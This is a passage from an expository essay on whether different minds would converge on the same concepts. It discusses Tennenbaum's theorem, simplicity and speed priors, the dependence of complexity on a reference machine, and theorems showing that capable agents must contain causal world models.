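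2. For every ordinary n, no number below n turns up on both lists within n steps. If only the ordinary numbers in the model had this property, it would hold for 0 and pass from each number to its successor without holding for everything, which contradicts induction. So some nonstandard number e has it too. Let X be the set of ordinary numbers that turn up on list A within e steps in the model. X contains all of A, since e is larger than any ordinary number of steps, and nothing from B. By step 1, no program can decide what belongs to X.
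3. One number can store a finite set in its prime factors. Counting 2 as prime number 0, the set {0, 2, 3} becomes 2 × 5 × 7 = 70. A nonstandard number can be divisible by infinitely many ordinary primes, so it can store an infinite set. A second use of induction shows that some element a of the model stores X.
4. Suppose a machine could add in the model. To find out whether 2 belongs to X, it could look for an element c such that five copies of c, plus a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, add up to a. PA proves that division with remainder always works, so the search must end. The remainder is 0 exactly when 2 belongs to X. The same method works for any other number, so the machine could decide X, which is impossible.

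Hermes and Kirst have checked several versions of the proof with Coq.

This is very close to what Minsky wanted. Anything that satisfies PA either has the structure of the ordinary numbers or has an addition that no program of any length can carry out, so his "unthinkably complicated" is, if anything, too mild. No nonstandard model is only somewhat harder to calculate with than the ordinary numbers. Smith notes, however, that some nonstandard models have a computable ordering, so a machine could tell which of two elements is larger even though it couldn't add them.

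### Computable rivals to weaker arithmetics

The theorem needs both multiplication and a good deal of induction. Without multiplication, a close alternative to arithmetic is easy to build. One consists of pairs (q, k), where q is zero or a positive fraction and k is an integer that can be negative only if q is positive. Pairs add term by term, so (1/2, −3) + (3/2, 5) = (2, 2). The larger of two pairs is the one with the larger fraction or, if the fractions are equal, the larger integer.

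The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on behave like ordinary numbers, and (1, 0) is larger than all of them. It has a predecessor, (1, −1), and a half, (1/2, 0). Division with remainder also works. For example, dividing (1, 7) by 3 gives (1/3, 2) with a remainder of (0, 1). In 1929 the Polish logician Mojżesz Presburger showed that a simple set of axioms is enough to prove or disprove every first-order statement about adding whole numbers. The pairs satisfy those axioms, so no first-order statement about addition and order can distinguish them from the ordinary numbers. Yet anyone who can handle fractions can calculate with them.

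No choice of multiplication can turn the pairs into a model of PA. Richard Kaye's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* shows that addition in a nonstandard model of PA is never computable, even on its own.

Another way to weaken PA is to keep multiplication and drop induction. Robinson arithmetic replaces all the induction axioms with the statement that every number except 0 has a predecessor. The Open Logic Project's *Computable Models of Arithmetic* describes a model of it with just one extra element, a. Adding anything to a gives a, and so does multiplying a by anything except 0. The element is also its own successor, which can be ruled out in PA because the proof requires induction.

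This alternative needs about as little time and memory as any could, and it resembles something people do. Someone who counts a few things exactly and calls any larger number "countless" would agree that countless plus one is countless.

Some computable rivals to ordinary arithmetic remain even when the theory includes some induction. John Shepherdson built a computable nonstandard model in which induction holds for every property that can be expressed without "for every" or "there is". It contains infinite numbers x and y such that y² = 2x², which is impossible for positive whole numbers. According to Kaye's *Diophantine problems*, Alessandro Berarducci and Margarita Otero extended Shepherdson's result to a slightly stronger theory. George Wilmers showed that Tennenbaum's theorem holds once induction covers statements that some numbers below a given bound satisfy an equation. Logicians have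 not yet settled whether it holds for theories between these two. A reasoner therefore needs much less than PA to exclude every computable rival, but it does need induction for more than individual equations.

### A different choice of basic terms

The theorem also depends on treating addition and multiplication as basic. An alien might start from something else, much as people can describe the same numbers as finite sets. A number written in binary can stand for the set of places that hold a 1, counting from 0 on the right. Thirteen is 1101, so it stands for {0, 2, 3}. Using this correspondence, we can translate PA into a theory of finite sets and back without losing anything.

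In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) uses this freedom to avoid the result. He replaces "x is a member of y" with a three-way relation S, such that x is a member of y exactly when S(x, y, z) holds for every z. The new theory is equivalent to PA, because each can define the other's basic terms. Yet it has a nonstandard model in which a machine can decide S for any three elements. The machine still can't compute addition in this model, and it can't decide membership because it would have to check infinitely many values of z.

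Pakhomov also proves that this escape fails for true arithmetic, the theory that contains every true first-order statement about the whole numbers, no matter which terms one treats as basic. But Duarte Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, shows that it works for theories quite close to true arithmetic. For any fixed n, one can add to PA all the true statements that open with n alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every", and some choice of basic terms still allows a computable nonstandard model.

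These results refute the idea that everything equivalent to PA is unusable in its nonstandard forms. They barely weaken Minsky's view of which ideas are easy to find. Pakhomov designed S to escape the theorem, using an elaborate construction in set theory. It is hard to see why a mind would find S before addition.

### From human limits to the ordinary numbers

Some philosophers have used Tennenbaum's theorem to argue from the limits of human minds to a unique number system. In *The Intended Model of Arithmetic*, Quinon and Zdanowski build on Halbach and Horsten's *Computational Structuralism* (2005) and ask which of the many models of PA people have in mind when they talk about numbers. They reason that numbers are for counting, so people must be able to add and multiply them. They also assume that people can compute only what a Turing machine can, which they call the psychological version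 of Church's thesis. If people's numbers also satisfy first-order induction, Tennenbaum's theorem implies that these numbers are the standard ones.

One attraction of this argument is that it derives the familiar order of the numbers without having to assume that each number is only finitely many steps from 0. However, Quinon and Zdanowski justify induction by saying that the numbers are exactly 0 and whatever one reaches from it by repeatedly adding 1. Anyone who already understands "repeatedly" in the intended sense has excluded the nonstandard numbers, and doesn't need Tennenbaum's theorem to rule them out.

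Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, raise a similar objection. They accept that the argument is sound but deny that it could help a sceptic who wonders how anyone grasps the standard numbers. Calling addition computable means that a machine always finishes it in a finite number of steps, so someone who doubts that we have a definite idea of a finite number will also doubt that we have one of computability.

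Button and Smith compare the argument with one that is plainly circular. It is easy to prove that a model of PA is standard if every number in it has only finitely many predecessors, but nobody would offer this to the sceptic as an explanation of "finite". Halbach and Horsten hope to avoid the circularity by treating computation as a practical ability to manipulate signs. Button and Smith reply that our practical abilities cover only fairly small numbers. If we appeal instead to what we could compute in principle, we mean what we could compute in any finite number of steps, so the explanation again relies on "finite". *Models and Computability* (2014) argues further that the theorem shows how parts of our talk about computation depend on which model of arithmetic we use.

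This objection seems right about explaining our own grasp of numbers, but it matters less for aliens. Smith allows that it may be sensible for us, as outsiders, to ask whether aliens whose theory looks like PA are talking about the ordinary numbers. We can then rely on our own understanding of "finite" and "computable". If the aliens' numbers satisfied PA and they had a procedure that could add any two of them, Tennenbaum's theorem would imply that they were talking about the ordinary numbers.

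We would still have to establish that the aliens had such a procedure. We could observe only a finite number of their sums, and these would also fit a system that starts to loop at some number too large for anyone to have reached. This would hardly matter in practice, because we would agree with them about every sum that either of us had ever done.

### Computable but not cheap

Tennenbaum's theorem separates what a machine can compute from what no machine can compute, however much time and memory it has. Minsky's argument depends on a finer distinction, among the things machines can compute. A mind that searches through programs could never have found an uncomputable addition, so the alternatives the theorem rules out were never counterexamples to his argument. The theorem matters here because it shows that every computable structure that satisfies PA is the ordinary numbers.

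A computable task may still take a machine longer than the age of the universe to finish. Some logicians study narrower classes of computable functions. *Punctually Standard and Nonstandard Models of Natural Numbers* (2026), for example, concerns models whose functions a machine can compute "promptly", though logicians' use of that word still allows running times far too long for any real computer.

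A limited mind might use alternatives to standard arithmetic that take little time and memory, such as a counter that loops or a single "countless" element. The axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) exclude these alternatives regardless of how little computation they need. Whether limited minds would also exclude them depends largely on whether they would accept the axioms, especially induction. Quinon and Zdanowski describe induction as a discovery of ancient mathematics that needs some justification. People must have counted and traded for a long time before anyone stated it, so a mind can evidently make considerable use of numbers without it.

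Minsky could answer that a mind short of time should want induction, because it replaces an endless series of checks with two. Anyone who designs spaceships presumably needs general laws about numbers as well as particular sums. This argument is plausible, but it rests on induction being useful, which no theorem about arithmetic can show.

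## Simplicity priors and the language they depend on

Minsky's third premise is that a search reaches simple processes before complicated ones. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length, contains a theorem very close to this premise. The theorem covers everything a computer can output, so it could apply to objects and causes as well as numbers. But it measures simplicity in a particular programming language and doesn't account for how long programs take to run. Both are problems for Minsky's argument, which is about minds that differ from each other and have limited time.

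### From program length to probability

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The length of any program that prints x is therefore an upper limit on K(x), but no program can calculate K for every object. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

Now suppose that you choose a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular ten-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An object usually has many programs, so its total chance of appearing is

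m(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x,

where l(p) is the length of p and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. If an object had just three programs, of 10, 12 and 12 bits, its weight would be 1/1,024 + 1/4,096 + 1/4,096, or about 1 in 683. To keep the total for all objects from exceeding 1, the theory forbids any program from being the beginning of another.

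The Solomonoff-Levin prior, which Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a simplicity prior. Before seeing any evidence, a reasoner who adopts it gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter programs.

The coding theorem connects the two quantities. In the form that Soler-Toscano and colleagues use, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

| −log₂ m(x) − K(x) | < c.

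m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. It is at least 2^(−K(x)) because the shortest program contributes that much by itself. It can't be much larger, because an object with enough long programs to add much more weight would also have a short one. This follows because a machine can run all programs in parallel and tally the weight of each output. Whenever an output's tally passes a new power of 1/2, say 2^(−n), the machine reserves a code word of about n bits for it. The weights add up to no more than 1, so there are enough code words, and each one serves as a short program for its output.

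A searcher who tries programs at random therefore needs about 2^K(x) attempts to find x. Up to a constant factor, that is about a million attempts for an object with a complexity of 20 bits and about a trillion for one with 40 bits. This supports Minsky's premise even for a search with no plan.

Natural selection, however, alters what an animal already has rather than building each program from scratch. The relevant quantity is therefore closer to K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that produces x given the existing machinery y. Different things could be easy to evolve for two species with different machinery.

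### The invariance theorem

Different reference machines give different values of K. The invariance theorem limits the difference: for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K on U and K on V differ by less than c for every object. The reason is that each machine can run a translator for the other's programs. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, writes the bound as

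K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x),

where K_U(V) is the number of bits U needs in order to imitate V. This translation cost is the same whether x is a word or a library.

This makes the choice of machine nearly irrelevant for very complex objects. If translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, their measures of an object's complexity can differ by at most 0.1% when that complexity is a million bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also explains that someone who uses the Solomonoff-Levin prior to predict a computable sequence of bits makes at most as many errors as the sequence's complexity in bits. Changing the machine therefore changes the limit on errors by at most a constant, however long the sequence is.

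Evidence can overcome a strong initial bias. An observation that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another shifts the odds by a factor of two, which offsets a one-bit difference in program length. Ninety such observations would cancel a 90-bit disadvantage. Minds that observe the same world should therefore come to agree about whatever their observations can test.

But observations can't decide between two ideas that predict the same things. For example, a mind that counts in rows of 1s and one that counts in Fibonacci numerals will get the same count for any flock of sheep. Minsky's argument is largely about which tools minds find first, and the initial ranking matters much more for that question.

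### A 10-bit advantage and a 50-bit translation

For short ideas, the constant can be larger than the complexities. Suppose idea A takes 100 bits on machine U and idea B takes 110. Weights of 2^(−K) then favour A by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Suppose also that translation between U and another machine V takes 50 bits in each direction. Under the theorem, A could then take 120 bits on V and B only 90, which would favour B by about a billion to one. At the extreme, A could take 150 bits and B 60.

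Applying Müller's inequality in both directions shows when A is guaranteed to stay simpler than B. A's shortest description can be at most K_V(U) bits longer on V than on U, and B's can be at most K_U(V) bits shorter. A therefore stays simpler if the combined length of the two translations, K_U(V) + K_V(U), is smaller than A's original advantage. In this example the translations take 100 bits and the advantage is only 10, so the inequality does not guarantee that the order is preserved.

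We can make the same estimate for Minsky's A-machines. The format that Soler-Toscano and colleagues use allows 10,000 Turing machines with two states and about 26.6 trillion with five. Specifying the four-rule A-machine, which has two states, therefore takes 13.3 bits, and specifying the five-state Fibonacci counter takes 44.6. The difference of about 31 bits is a rough guide to the difference in Kolmogorov complexity, since either machine might have a shorter description. An alien might find the Fibonacci counter first if translating between its language and ours took more than 31 bits in total for both directions.

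This makes Minsky's sparseness principle more precise. If the rivals to his special ideas really are vastly more complicated, the difference could exceed the combined length of the programs that translate between two minds' languages in each direction, and both minds would still rank the ideas the same way. A rival that is only slightly more complicated in one language could be simpler in the other.

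### Müller's search for a natural machine

Some reference machines look contrived. Müller takes a random string of a million bits, which on an ordinary machine has a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a machine that prints this string when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal, but it gives the random string a weight of at least one half.

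A contrived machine can need only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller hoped to use this asymmetry to identify natural machines, on the theory that unnatural ones are hard to imitate. After a machine has read part of its input, it behaves like some other machine, so he considered a random walk in which universal machines turn into one another as they read random bits. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares would be natural weights for averaging complexity over all machines.

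Müller proved that the walk does not settle. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A walk that starts at the first machine has about a 29% chance of following the chain forever. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, including one in which a certain input word resets every machine to a standard one. But no such set is uniquely natural, because relabelling the outputs of every machine in it gives another set that works equally well.

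He compares the relabelling to describing a box of gas. Listing the particles' positions before their velocities, or the other way round, may change the complexity of the description. A more drastic relabelling could swap a row of a million 1s with a random string of the same length, making the row complicated and the random string simple.

Müller proves that his own approach cannot remove the dependence on a machine. He concludes that every other attempt must fail too, but this assumes that all computable relabellings are equally legitimate. Measuring how complicated the exchange in the last example is requires choosing a language. Most people would call the exchange complicated, but in doing so they would be making the choice they were trying to avoid.

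### Bad priors for agents that act

The choice of language is a bigger problem for minds that act as well as predict. AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment by a simplicity prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can behave in almost any way, depending on the reference machine used to define the prior.

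One of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the dogmatic prior, can keep an agent following any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. It is a universal prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never rewards it again if it deviates. If the prior treats this environment as a hundred times as likely as all the others together, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then deviating has an expected reward of less than 0.01. The agent will therefore follow the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

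Experience doesn't correct the mistake. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one, so the relative odds it assigns to the two never change. The agent would have to disobey to find out which one it is in, and it considers that too dangerous. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly but follows a policy that gets only every third bit right. It never improves, although random guessing would do better.

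They note an exception for a class of environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided it cares about the increasingly distant future. They also note that an agent with an extra drive to explore can overcome its prior, though it must sometimes do things it knows are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Animals can't always recover from mistakes, so two species could keep different taboos indefinitely even though each predicts its own experience well. Natural selection would tend to remove taboos that were too harmful, but it could leave many others.

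### Whether similar physics makes translation cheap

Minsky could reply that real minds don't use arbitrary machines. Any brain has to fit into limited space, run on limited energy and be assembled by a process that can actually happen. A brain with a random million-bit string wired into it is possible, but nothing would cause one to be built. If physical limits favour similar basic operations everywhere, a short program may be enough to translate between different minds' languages, and those minds will rank most ideas in the same order of simplicity.

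This is a reasonable answer to Müller's contrived machine. Mathematics can't supply a reference point, but physics might, by making some machines easier to build than others. The most common outputs of different kinds of small program also broadly agree, which gives this answer a little support. But nobody has derived a particular reference machine, or a narrow class of them, from physical limits.

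Short translations between machines are not always enough, either. Leike and Hutter calculate how many bits it takes to translate between an ordinary machine and a dogmatic one. With the numbers above, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs little more than a description of itself, the policy and the threshold of 0.01. If the policy is as simple as doing nothing, both translations can be quite short. They also point out that requiring short translations to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of that standard.

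The A-machine's lead of 31 bits is not large by this measure. Specifying a Turing machine with four states takes about 33 bits, so two translators that fit into 31 bits together would have to be very simple. The invariance theorem therefore probably doesn't guarantee that aliens would find A-machines before Fibonacci counters. They might well do so anyway, because the theorem describes the worst case, and a language can be very different from ours and still rank the two in the same order.

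Evolved brains are also likely to differ more than physics requires. A bat has elaborate machinery for interpreting echoes, so it can express ideas that use this machinery in short programs. A species that had never needed the machinery would require a long program to reproduce it. The reply therefore works best for ideas with a very large advantage over the alternatives. When the advantage is small, the outcome depends more on a species' history and surroundings than on limits that all minds share.

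### Adding running time

Even on an agreed machine, a searcher with limited time has to consider how long a program runs as well as how long it is. The coding theorem doesn't account for running time, so a program that finishes at once counts the same as one of the same length that runs for a billion years. The searcher also can't wait for every program to halt, since some never will.

Levin proposed a measure that counts both costs:

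Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to output x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The logarithm in Kt reflects how a search can divide its time among programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search that works in phases. Phase i runs every program of length l, up to i bits, for 2^(i−l) steps, so each extra bit halves the time a program receives. The search finds x in the first phase where i is at least Kt(x). Kt therefore measures how soon a sensibly organised search would find something, which is what Minsky needs.

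Suppose that one program for x has 30 bits and runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, while another has 60 bits and runs for 2⁸ steps, or 256. The first scores 30 + 40 = 70 and the second 60 + 8 = 68, so the search finds the longer program in phase 68, two phases before the shorter one. If only length mattered, the shorter program would be about a billion times as likely as the longer one.

One can also turn running time into a prior. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which *The New AI* describes as based on the fastest way of describing objects instead of the shortest. It follows from a postulate that everything no program can compute within t steps has a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, each program contributes

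2^(−2l(p)) / t(p, x).

This prior penalizes length twice, because a longer program appears in a later phase and also has less weight within its phase. Filan and colleagues propose a variant, S_Kt, that penalizes length only once, with each program contributing 2^(−l(p)) / t(p, x). The two priors rank the example programs differently.

| Prior | 30 bits, 2⁴⁰ steps | 60 bits, 2⁸ steps | Favoured program |
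|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | Shorter, by 2³⁰ |
| S_Kt | 2⁻⁷⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁸ | Faster, by 4 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 2⁻¹²⁸ | Shorter, by about 2²⁸ |

Both speed priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate, yet they give opposite answers. Which program a mind should prefer therefore depends on how it trades time against program length, not only on the fact that its time is limited.

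### What limited searchers can guarantee

A predictor that uses S_Kt still learns well. Filan and colleagues prove that its number of errors grows only logarithmically on any fixed sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the sequence's length). They prove a similar result for Schmidhuber's prior.

But no program can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, another program could use it to generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor would be wrong every time, which contradicts the theorem that it makes few errors on such sequences. A mind limited to polynomial time therefore can't use the ideal method for a world with the same limit. It needs shortcuts, and these results don't imply that different minds would choose the same ones.

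A coding theorem is also harder to prove once time is limited, because the machine that tallies the weight of every output needs unlimited time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes the ideal result: if an efficient random process produces x with probability δ, then Kt(x) should be about log₂(1/δ). It was unclear whether this was true. Lu, Oliveira and Zimand proved a version for programs that can flip coins, though *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) notes that their bound is weaker than the ideal.

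This leaves a gap in the case for random searches such as mutation. A short, fast program is certainly easy to find, but it is less certain that whatever a limited random search often finds has such a program. A search that works in phases avoids the problem because it is designed to reach objects in order of Kt.

### Different budgets, different concepts

The 30-bit program in the example is like a law of gravity from which one can calculate the tides, and the 60-bit program is like a tide table, which is longer but quicker to use. A mind that can spare only a million steps has to use the table, while a mind with more time but room for only 40 bits has to use the law. Both would predict the same tides, but only the second would have the idea of gravity.

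The same thing happens with a fixed time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines time-bounded complexity as the best compression that can be decompressed within a given time. If these two programs were the only ones for x, its complexity would be 60 bits with a limit of a million steps and 30 bits with a limit of two trillion. Reasoners with very different time limits should therefore sometimes expect different concepts.

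Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

l(P) + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ].

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure this observer can find. The second term, the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once one has the program, is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

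This differs from Kt because predicting something can be much harder than producing it. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that, if cryptographers are right, no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. Kt is low for such a string because the generator and the seed together form a short, fast program that produces it. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly the highest possible and its epiplexity is close to constant, so an observer without the seed sees noise and learns almost nothing. Kt is therefore more useful for predicting what a search will find, while epiplexity is more useful for predicting what a mind can learn by watching.

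Limited observers sometimes need more structure than powerful ones. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule determines which cells on a grid are alive at each step. An observer with enough computing power can apply the rule repeatedly, but one with less can do better by learning about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. This takes a longer program but much less computation.

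Finzi and colleagues tested the idea by training neural networks to predict the state of a one-dimensional cellular automaton, rule 54, many steps ahead. One version predicted the final state directly, while the other could work through the intermediate states. With little computing power, the direct version did better, and its epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. Past a certain threshold, the step-by-step version suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. The researchers think the step-by-step version had probably learned to apply the automaton's short rule.

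This fits Minsky's view that minds need objects because they lack the resources to manage without them. It also suggests that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the same objects. But Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon. They think more computing power usually reveals more structure in natural data, at least within realistic limits on computation. A more powerful mind might keep a weaker one's concepts and add others. Epiplexity can't confirm this, because it measures the amount of structure and not its content, and it still depends on a reference machine.

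Learners with equal budgets may not arrive at the same concepts either. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The position-first format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead in a new position. The difference in epiplexity disappeared when the models had very little computing power, probably because they learned only superficial patterns that both formats shared.

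## Proofs that capable agents must represent causes

Results about program length depend on the choice of programming language. Theorems that start from what an agent achieves avoid that choice, because an agent that succeeds at certain tasks must behave in ways that reflect certain facts about the world, whatever language it thinks in. Several of these theorems concern causes, which Minsky thought every mind needs in order to connect what it notices with what it can do.

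The idea predates the proofs and appears in the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. But as Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the paper's theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state in a fixed way, without randomness. A regulator that does the same thing whatever the state would meet that condition.

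### A barometer and a storm

Suppose a sailor decides each morning whether to sail or stay in harbour, with only a barometer to go by. The air pressure is low on 30 days in 100, and the barometer is always right. Storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, which makes 24 + 7 = 31 storms in 100 days. The sailor scores a point for sailing on a calm day or staying in on a stormy one.

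The best policy is to stay in when the needle reads low. It is right on 24 of the low days and 63 of the others, or 87 days in 100. The sailor can find this policy from the correlation alone, and would do just as well even if they believed that the needle causes storms.

Now suppose someone jams the needle at "low" and tells the sailor it is jammed. There are still 31 storms in 100 days. A sailor who knows that the needle only shows the pressure will ignore it, sail every day and score 69. One who thinks the needle causes storms will expect them on 80% of days, stay in every day and score 31. The records from before the needle jammed fit both beliefs equally well.

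### From low regret to a causal model

Richens and Everitt's theorem generalises this example. They model the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on that decision and the state of the environment.

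A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as jamming the needle or reversing its readings. The agent knows which intervention has occurred but can't practise in the changed environment. Its regret is the average utility it loses by not following the best policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

With the needle jammed, the mistaken sailor's regret is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 points a day.

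Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays below a small bound under all local interventions and random mixtures of them, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the regret is zero, the model is exact. Otherwise, the possible error in each probability grows in proportion to the bound, and the model may omit weak effects. They also prove the converse, that an agent can use an approximate causal model to find policies with low regret.

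The proof infers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the sailor thinks a storm is, once the needle has jammed at "low". Call this probability p. The observer describes a mixture in which the needle is always jammed and, with probability 1 − q, something also forces a storm. The chance of a calm day is then q(1 − p). The best decision changes from staying to sailing when this chance passes one half, at

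q = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

A sailor who switches at q = 0.72 must put p at about 0.31. If the needle jams at "high" instead, the sailor switches at the same point, so the needle has no effect on storms. The observer can then ask what the sailor would do if the pressure itself were fixed while the needle stayed jammed. With high pressure, the sailor switches at 0.56, which gives p = 0.1. With low pressure, the sailor starts out staying in, so the observer mixes in a forced calm. The sailor then switches at 0.625, which gives p = 0.8, since 0.625 × 0.8 is one half. Because p changes with the pressure, pressure affects storms. The full proof repeats this method, working back from the utility along each chain of causes.

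A sailor whose regret can reach 0.02 may switch at any chance of calm between 49% and 51%, so the observer can only place p between 0.30 and 0.32. If the regret can reach 0.04, the observer can only place it between 0.28 and 0.34.

The observer can work out what the pressure does even though the sailor never sees it, because the theorem requires agents to cope with changes to hidden variables but not to observe them. However, the list of variables must include every common cause, and the observer must know the agent's utility function. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not alter the environment, which is true for a sailor and the weather but not for most problems of control. They expect the theorem to hold without this assumption. The theorem does fail in a few finely tuned cases, such as when a cause changes how much an outcome varies but not its average.

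The most demanding condition is the range of interventions the agent must handle. A variable with two values can be left alone, fixed at either value or reversed, so three such variables allow 4³ = 64 combinations, before counting mixtures of them. No real agent faces every possible intervention. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to reveal a less complete model, and a sailor needs no causal model if nobody ever touches the needle.

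### Models recovered from multi-step goals

A proof can also vary an agent's goals while keeping its environment fixed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Here δ is a failure rate, meaning that the agent achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

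They prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3. An agent will pull the lever ten times, and it can choose either the goal that the gate opens at most r times or the goal that it opens more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. The first goal succeeds with probability 38% if r is 2 and 65% if r is 3, so a perfect agent starts to choose it when r reaches 3. That switching point suggests that the gate opens with probability about 0.3, and goals with more pulls give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late.

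The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.3.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Long goals can thus make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,001 has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 101. But if P is 0.001, even a perfect agent at depth 101 has a bound of about 0.0045, more than four times P, so it may know almost nothing about such rare events.

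An agent that cares only about the next step needs no model. To reach a given state immediately, it only has to know which action is most likely to lead there. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be compatible with any value of P.

They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered models still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the result may not depend on competence at every goal.

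A model of this kind predicts what follows from each action, which is close to Minsky's definition of a cause. But when two variables change in the same step, the model's probabilities usually don't determine which one affects the other. An agent could reach all its goals without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse, unless one of its actions changed one without the other.

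The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Which version better fits a living creature is debatable, since natural selection depends on actual survival but a creature can plan only around what it perceives.

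Cifuentes adds that the goals he considers have no deadline, so the agent can achieve them by committing to an option and then wandering at random. He notes that a penalty for taking time might make the theorem false. The minds Minsky describes are short of time, so any argument from the theorem to Minsky's conclusion has a serious gap.

### The smallest optimal predictor

A mind that only watches and predicts has no policy to query. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved a result for this case, which they summarise in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (2000). It concerns the smallest model that predicts a process's series of symbols as well as possible. Two past series belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form a model called the epsilon-machine.

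In one simple series of 0s and 1s, a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. A third of the symbols are 1s, so storing the state takes 0.92 bits on average. A model that stores the last two symbols predicts equally well but has three equally common states (00, 01 and 10), which take 1.58 bits.

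*Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves that the epsilon-machine is the smallest accurate predictor and that it is unique. An equally accurate predictor can't put two pasts with different futures into one state, because it would then predict the future of at least one of them less well. Each of its states therefore lies inside one of the epsilon-machine's causal states, so it stores at least as much information as the epsilon-machine does. If it stores the same amount, its states match the causal states one to one, differing only in name.

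This is the uniqueness Minsky wanted, and it comes from a form of economy. But it assumes that both minds observe the same series of symbols and predict it perfectly. The name "causal state" can also mislead. *Causal blankets* (2020) explains that these states are guaranteed to support claims about what would happen if things were different only when one observes the whole system. Otherwise, they are merely predictive. For example, a mind that has recorded only needle readings and storms could have the smallest optimal predictor of both and still not know what jamming the needle would do.

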